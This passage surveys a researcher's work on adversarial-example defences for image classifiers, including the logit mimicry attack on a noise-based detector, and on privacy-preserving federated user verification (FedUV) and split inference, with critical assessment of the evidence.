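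*Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) tested a different defence that blanks out much of each image at random before classifying it. As with random frame sampling in videos, attackers do not know which parts of the input the network will use. Because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, the best network still classified 83.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with 90% of the pixel values missing, compared with 93.9% for a standard network on complete images. In the strongest version of the defence, the network averages its answers over ten random samples of the image and rejects the image if the probabilities are too evenly spread. At high drop rates, this version was about as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones when the attacker could change only 3% of the pixels.

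Dropping Pixels tested its defense against a partly adaptive attack. The attack averaged over ten random samples of each image, so it accounted for the missing pixels, but it did not specifically try to evade the rejection step. The team described the work as preliminary.

### Imitating ordinary images

Hosseini's last attack from his time at Washington was on another research group's defence. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, had proposed a way to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and chooses the label with the highest one. Noise changes the scores of an ordinary image only a little. Roth and colleagues found that it partly undoes an adversarial change, so the score of the true label rises relative to that of the wrong one. If $y$ is the label that the classifier chose, $z$ any other label,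 $f$ the scores and $\eta$ the noise, their test computes the average change

$$g_z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)) - (f_z(x) - f_y(x))\big]$$

and flags the image if this is unusually large for any $z$. For example, suppose that a classifier scores a picture 12 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". If it is an ordinary picture of a cat, noise might change the scores to 11.5 and 4.2, so $g$ is 0.7. If it is an altered picture of a dog, noise might change them to 7 and 8, so $g$ is 9. Roth and colleagues reported a true positive rate of 99% at a false positive rate of about 1%, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also wrote that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

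Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, showed that one could. Roth and colleagues had considered attackers who make their adversarial changes robust to noise, and this only partly worked. Hosseini's team instead copied the scores of ordinary images. For each label $t$, they computed the average scores of ordinary images with that label, both without noise ($h_t$) and with it ($h'_t$). They then looked for a slightly altered image $x'$ that minimised

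$$\alpha\,\|f(x') - h_t\| + (1-\alpha)\,\|f(x'+\eta) - h'_t\|$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$. They called this the logit mimicry attack. They also strengthened the defence by training a small neural network to detect adversarial examples from the same scores. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5%, all with the same amount of noise.

| Detector | Standard attack | Logit mimicry | Adaptive attack on the retrained detector |
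|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test by Roth and colleagues | 99.9% | 2.2% | – |
| Small neural network | 100% | 1.6% | – |
| The same, retrained on mimicry examples | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| The same, retrained over 25 rounds of attack | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

At other noise levels, the first two detectors caught even fewer mimicry examples. The 2.2% rate is below the 5% at which the test flagged ordinary images, so the adversarial examples looked more typical than real images. This is plausible because the attack targets the average scores of a class, and most real images are some way from that average. Retraining seemed to help until the team also included the detector in the attack's objective.

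Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logits "cannot be used to detect adversarial examples". Their evidence comes from one network design, ResNet-56, and one dataset, CIFAR-10. It refutes the claim that an informed attacker cannot evade the test, because one counterexample is enough, but it does not establish the general conclusion. They did not repeat the attack on ImageNet, and the failure of one small type of detector over 25 rounds does not rule out a better one.

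In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues independently broke the same test on a different network, also using CIFAR-10. They imitated the scores of one real image from another class instead of a class average. The test caught 17% of these examples, and none once the attack also allowed for noise. They credit Hosseini and colleagues with a very similar attack. They also broke twelve other recent defences, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

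The test may still be useful against weaker attackers. When Mahmood and colleagues gave attackers only black-box access, the test raised accuracy on adversarial examples by an average of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

Hosseini's own NULL labelling would probably fail the standard he applied to Roth and colleagues. In the 2019 paper, he and his co-authors argue that a defender must assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the model's parameters are secret. An attacker with the parameters of a NULL-labelling classifier could search for changes that lower the NULL probability and raise that of a wrong label. Hosseini's team trained a detector in a similar way, on fresh adversarial examples over 25 rounds, and it caught only 2.9% of the final attacks. The 2017 paper claims protection only for black-box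 systems, so a successful attack using the parameters would not contradict its results. But an attacker without the parameters could still train a substitute by the same NULL-labelling method on much more data, and the team tried neither attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the mimicry attack would probably not work on a detector built on an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to imitate the scores of another class on such a classifier. They left this combination for others to test.

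Adversarial training still offers only partial protection. Fazlija and colleagues tested a network from 2020 that ranked as the most robust ResNet-50 against small changes to each pixel. Six attacks not limited to small changes succeeded on 8% to 92% of photographs. Hosseini's colour shift succeeded on 14%, far below its success rate against the Madry network on CIFAR-10, though the team had selected clear photographs of single objects that the network classified correctly. The attack that succeeded on 92% recolours whole regions of a photograph, and participants rated its pictures the least real.

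## Training user verification without sharing private data

At Qualcomm, Hosseini worked on user verification, in which a device decides whether a voice, face or handwriting sample belongs to its owner. The model needs training examples from many people, because one trained on voices from few ages and accents will not reliably reject strangers. Collecting those examples centrally would require thousands of people to share recordings of their voices and images of their faces.

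Federated learning trains one shared model across many devices while each device keeps its raw data. In the most common version, federated averaging, a server starts each round by sending the current model to a random group of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the updated parameters. The server then averages them, giving more weight to devices with more examples.

### Why the usual training conflicts with privacy

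A verification model $g$ turns an input $x$ into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with other such lists. Each user $u$ also has a reference embedding $w_u$, and the device accepts an input whose embedding is close enough to it. For an input from user $y$, training usually minimises

$$d(g(x), w_y) - \lambda \min_{u \neq y} d(g(x), w_u)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term pulls the input towards its owner's embedding, and the second pushes it away from the nearest embedding of anyone else. Without the push, training could succeed perfectly by turning every input and every reference into the same point, and the device would then accept everybody. But a device can compute the push only if it has other people's embeddings.

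Those embeddings are sensitive. *Improving Federated Learning Face Recognition via Privacy-Agnostic Clusters* (2022) used them in experiments to find photographs of the same people in a large collection and to reconstruct their faces well enough to identify them.

*Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (2020) offered a partial solution called FedAwS. Each device trains the model only to pull the embeddings of its user's data toward that user's reference embedding, and the server moves apart any reference embeddings that are too close together. This prevents users from seeing each other's embeddings, but the server still sees them all.

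### Random embeddings

In Hosseini's first method, Federated User Authentication (2020), each user's device creates its own embedding, a random binary vector that it keeps secret and never changes. In each training round, the device trains the shared model to map its owner's voice to that vector, and returns only the model. After training, the device accepts a recording if the model's output is close enough to the vector.

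This works because long random vectors are almost always far apart. Two random vectors of length $c$ differ in $c/2$ positions on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c}/2$. At 511 bits, that is about 255 positions, give or take 11. A model that gave everyone the same output could match at most one person's vector, so training no longer favors collapsing to a single point. The output length does not depend on the number of users, so new people can join without changing the model's last layer. Hosseini and his co-authors tested the method on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' speech from online videos, and reported that it reliably rejected people who had not taken part in training.

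### FedUV and its codewords

Random vectors are very likely, but not certain, to be far apart. Federated User Verification (FedUV), which Hosseini and colleagues presented in 2021, guarantees a minimum distance by using an error-correcting code. Such codes, invented to protect messages from noise, add check bits to each message so that any two of the resulting codewords differ in at least $d_{\min}$ positions.

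The server sends each user a unique 32-bit ID. The user's device then appends at least 32 random bits and uses the code to convert the result into a codeword $v_u$ of $c$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The ID makes the codeword unique, and the random bits keep it hidden from the server.

All users jointly train the network $g$ and a set of $c$ vectors, the rows of a matrix $W$. A user's reference embedding is $W^T v_u$, which is the sum of the shared vectors after the codeword has set the sign of each. Everyone has the vectors, but only the user knows the signs. Each device minimises

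$$\ell_{\text{pos}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{c}\, v_y^T\, \sigma(W g(x))\right)$$

where $\sigma$ rescales the output to length $\sqrt{c}$, the same as a codeword's. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{c} v_y^T \sigma(W g(x))$ also serves as the score at test time. It is 1 if the output equals the codeword and $-1$ if every sign is reversed. The device accepts an input whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

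An example with eight-bit codewords shows why no push is necessary. Suppose that Ann and Ben have

$$v_{\text{Ann}} = (+,+,+,+,+,+,+,+), \qquad v_{\text{Ben}} = (+,+,+,+,-,-,-,-)$$

Once the model has learned to turn Ben's voice into Ben's codeword, Ben scores 1 on his own phone and $(4-4)/8 = 0$ on Ann's. If a noisy recording flips the last sign, he scores 0.75 on his own phone and 0.25 on Ann's, so a threshold of 0.5 still accepts him on his phone and rejects him on Ann's. If Ben's codeword differed from Ann's only in the last position, even a perfect recording of Ben would score 0.75 on Ann's phone and unlock it. The distance between codewords thus replaces the push, and Ben's phone never needs Ann's codeword.

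Hosseini and colleagues used BCH codes, a standard family of error-correcting codes, in three lengths. If two codewords differ in $\Delta$ positions, a perfect output for one user scores $1 - 2\Delta/c$ on the other's device. This formula gives the last column of the table.

| Codeword length | Minimum distance | Highest possible score on another user's device |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 21 | 0.67 |
| 255 | 59 | 0.54 |
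| 511 | 175 | 0.32 |

Random vectors would have worked about as well as the code for the 1,000 users in the experiments. The chance that any two of 1,000 random 511-bit vectors differ in fewer than 175 positions is less than one in a million. The code's advantage is that it guarantees a minimum distance between every two users' vectors, however many users join.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the loss reaches zero only when the output equals the user's codeword, and the limits in the table follow from this. They also state in their theorem that minimising the pull minimises the push, which is not strictly true. In the example, an output of eight minus signs for Ben's voice would score $-1$ on Ann's phone, lower than the 0 that Ben's own codeword gets. But a verification system only needs other people's scores to be low, and the code ensures that. More importantly, the proof covers only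 inputs for which the model has learned the codeword perfectly, not new recordings or strangers, so error rates have to be measured experimentally.

One experiment tested the theorem's practical claim on handwriting data. Accuracy rose faster in the early rounds when training used both the push and the pull than when it used the pull alone, but by the end the two were nearly the same.

### Results for voice, face and handwriting

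Hosseini and colleagues simulated 1,000 users for each kind of data:

- **Voice:** two-second clips from VoxCeleb, with 25 training clips per speaker.
- **Face:** small photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, with 20 training images per person.
- **Handwriting:** sets of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one person's writing, with 50 training sets per writer. The team built this collection, MNIST-UV, from existing images.

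They compared FedUV with FedAwS and with ordinary federated training of a classifier that has one output per user, which reveals the embeddings to everyone. Training ran for 20,000 rounds with ten users per round.

All the methods could accept more than 80% of the owner's attempts (the true positive rate) while accepting fewer than 10% of impostors' attempts (the false positive rate). FedUV did about as well as FedAwS, and longer codewords improved its results. Ordinary federated training did better than both in most cases, especially at true positive rates above 90%, so hiding the embeddings reduced accuracy somewhat. All the methods did worse on new samples from the same users than on the training data, and worse still on people who had not taken part in training. The paper plots these results as curves and does not list a separate error rate for each kind of data.

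These results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well they would work on real phones. A phone lock that accepted close to one impostor in ten would provide poor security. The voice test may also have been too easy, because each speaker's clips came from videos recorded in one setting, so background sound could have helped tell speakers apart.

Each device sets its own threshold $\tau$ by collecting some inputs from its owner and picking the value that accepts a chosen share of them, such as 90%. This controls how often the device accepts its owner, but the device has no samples from impostors to check how often it would accept them. In the 2023 demonstration by Qualcomm and Microsoft, Mandke and colleagues tuned the threshold on a public collection of other people's data. They also enrolled each new user by averaging the embeddings of a few voice samples, which required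 no codeword or further training. The demonstration moved FedUV from simulation to devices with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, but its paper gives no error rates.

### What the privacy claim covers

FedUV never sends a user's codeword or reference embedding to the server or to other users. The server knows the ID and the code, but to guess the codeword it would have to try more than four billion combinations of random bits. Hosseini and colleagues give no formal proof of privacy. They acknowledge that, as in federated learning generally, an attacker may be able to recover training data from the model or from the updates that devices send. They suggest, but did not test, adding noise to the updates or using secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update from many devices.

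FedUV's loss formula suggests that the method needs such protection. Without the rescaling, training on an input $x$ would change $W$ in proportion to $v_y\, g(x)^T$. Every row of $W$ would therefore move along the same line, forwards where the codeword has $+1$ and backwards where it has $-1$. A server that saw one user's update could sort the rows into two groups by direction. It could then use the ID, which it issued and which forms part of the codeword, to tell which group is which and recover the whole codeword. Rescaling blurs the pattern but probably does not hide it early in training, and the error-correcting code would help the server fix mistakes.

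Hosseini had used this kind of informed attack against other people's defences, but the FedUV paper does not test it. Without secure aggregation or enough noise, FedUV probably does not keep the codeword secret from a server that inspects individual updates. FedUV's main advantage over FedAwS was keeping embeddings from the server.

### Criticism and later methods

Later researchers mostly criticised FedUV's accuracy. In *IPFed*, Kaga, Suzuki and Takahashi (2023) objected that both of Hosseini's methods assign embeddings without considering how similar people are, for example in race or gender. Park and Yun, who had co-authored FedUV, made the same criticism of it in *FedHide* (2024).

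Kaga and his colleagues at Hitachi returned to using a server to spread embeddings apart, but disguised the embeddings first. In each round, a second server sends all devices the same random rotation. Each device rotates its embedding and sends the result to the main server, which spreads the embeddings apart and returns them. The device then reverses the rotation. Because rotation preserves distances, the main server can spread the embeddings without receiving the originals. Kaga and his colleagues prove that the spreading step gives the same result as in *FedFace* (2021), a version of FedAwS for faces.

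They started from a face-recognition model trained on 9,000 people and continued with federated training on 1,000 more. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1% on two standard face benchmarks.

| Training after the first 9,000 people | IJB-A | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.21% | 80.60% |
| Fixed embeddings | 72.71% | 80.06% |
| FedFace | 74.76% | 79.77% |
| IPFed | 75.70% | 80.73% |

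Training with fixed embeddings was worse than no further training. The fixed embeddings were apparently each person's average embedding under the original model, not codewords, so they reflected similarities between people. The experiment suggests that adjusting embeddings during training helps, but it did not test FedUV, so it does not show how much FedUV loses by using codewords.

IPFed's privacy also rests on the strong assumption that an attacker can see the data of only one party. Every device receives the rotation, so a main server that controlled even one device could undo it for everyone. Kaga and colleagues argue that IPFed is secure but don't test any attacks.

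In FedHide, each device shares a substitute for its embedding, made by mixing the real one with the substitutes of its nearest neighbours. Park and Yun measured leakage as the share of substitutes that were closer to their own user's real embedding than to anyone else's. On voice data, FedAwS had an equal error rate (the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 12.3%. Its leakage was 100% because it shares the real embeddings. One setting of FedHide reduced leakage to 27.8% with an error rate of 11.9%. A stricter setting reduced it to 0.8%, but the error rate rose to 15.0%. Park and Yun did not include FedUV in this comparison. They acknowledge that FedHide has no privacy guarantee and that an attacker who watched many rounds might recover the real embedding.

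Not all researchers hide embeddings completely. Meng, Fang and He (2025), in *Federated Learning with Feature Space Separation for Speaker Recognition*, send a reference point for each speaker between the devices and the server, which FedUV was meant to avoid. Others work on defending against participants who send harmful updates, a threat that FedUV does not address. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) describes a speaker-identification method that limits such attackers' influence. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Learning Framework for Biometric Authentication at the Edge*, add an optional check that each update came from an approved training program.

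### Hiding information when a server runs part of the model

Hosseini also worked on privacy for trained models that a device is too weak to run alone. In split inference, the device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. The features may reveal more than the task requires, such as a person's mood when the server only needs to recognise a face. In *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks* (2021), Samragh, Hosseini and colleagues remove from the features whatever the server's first layer does not use. If that layer only added two features together, the device could replace the values 5 and 2 with 3.5 and 3.5 without changing the result. The device can also remove parts that affect the result only slightly, which lowers accuracy a little.

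The team tested the removal method against an attacker who knew the method, the models and the training data. On face and handwriting images, it usually gave a better balance of accuracy and privacy than training a model to hide one known attribute. When the task was to detect smiles, it made gender, make-up and lipstick much harder to infer, but it failed to hide high cheekbones and open mouths, which tend to go with smiling.

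These tests measured whether an attacker could guess particular attributes, but not whether the attacker could reconstruct the picture. In *InfoDecom*, Deng, Lu and Duan cite later attacks that recover original inputs from the features sent in split inference. They add that defences often greatly reduce accuracy, particularly when the device runs only a few layers.
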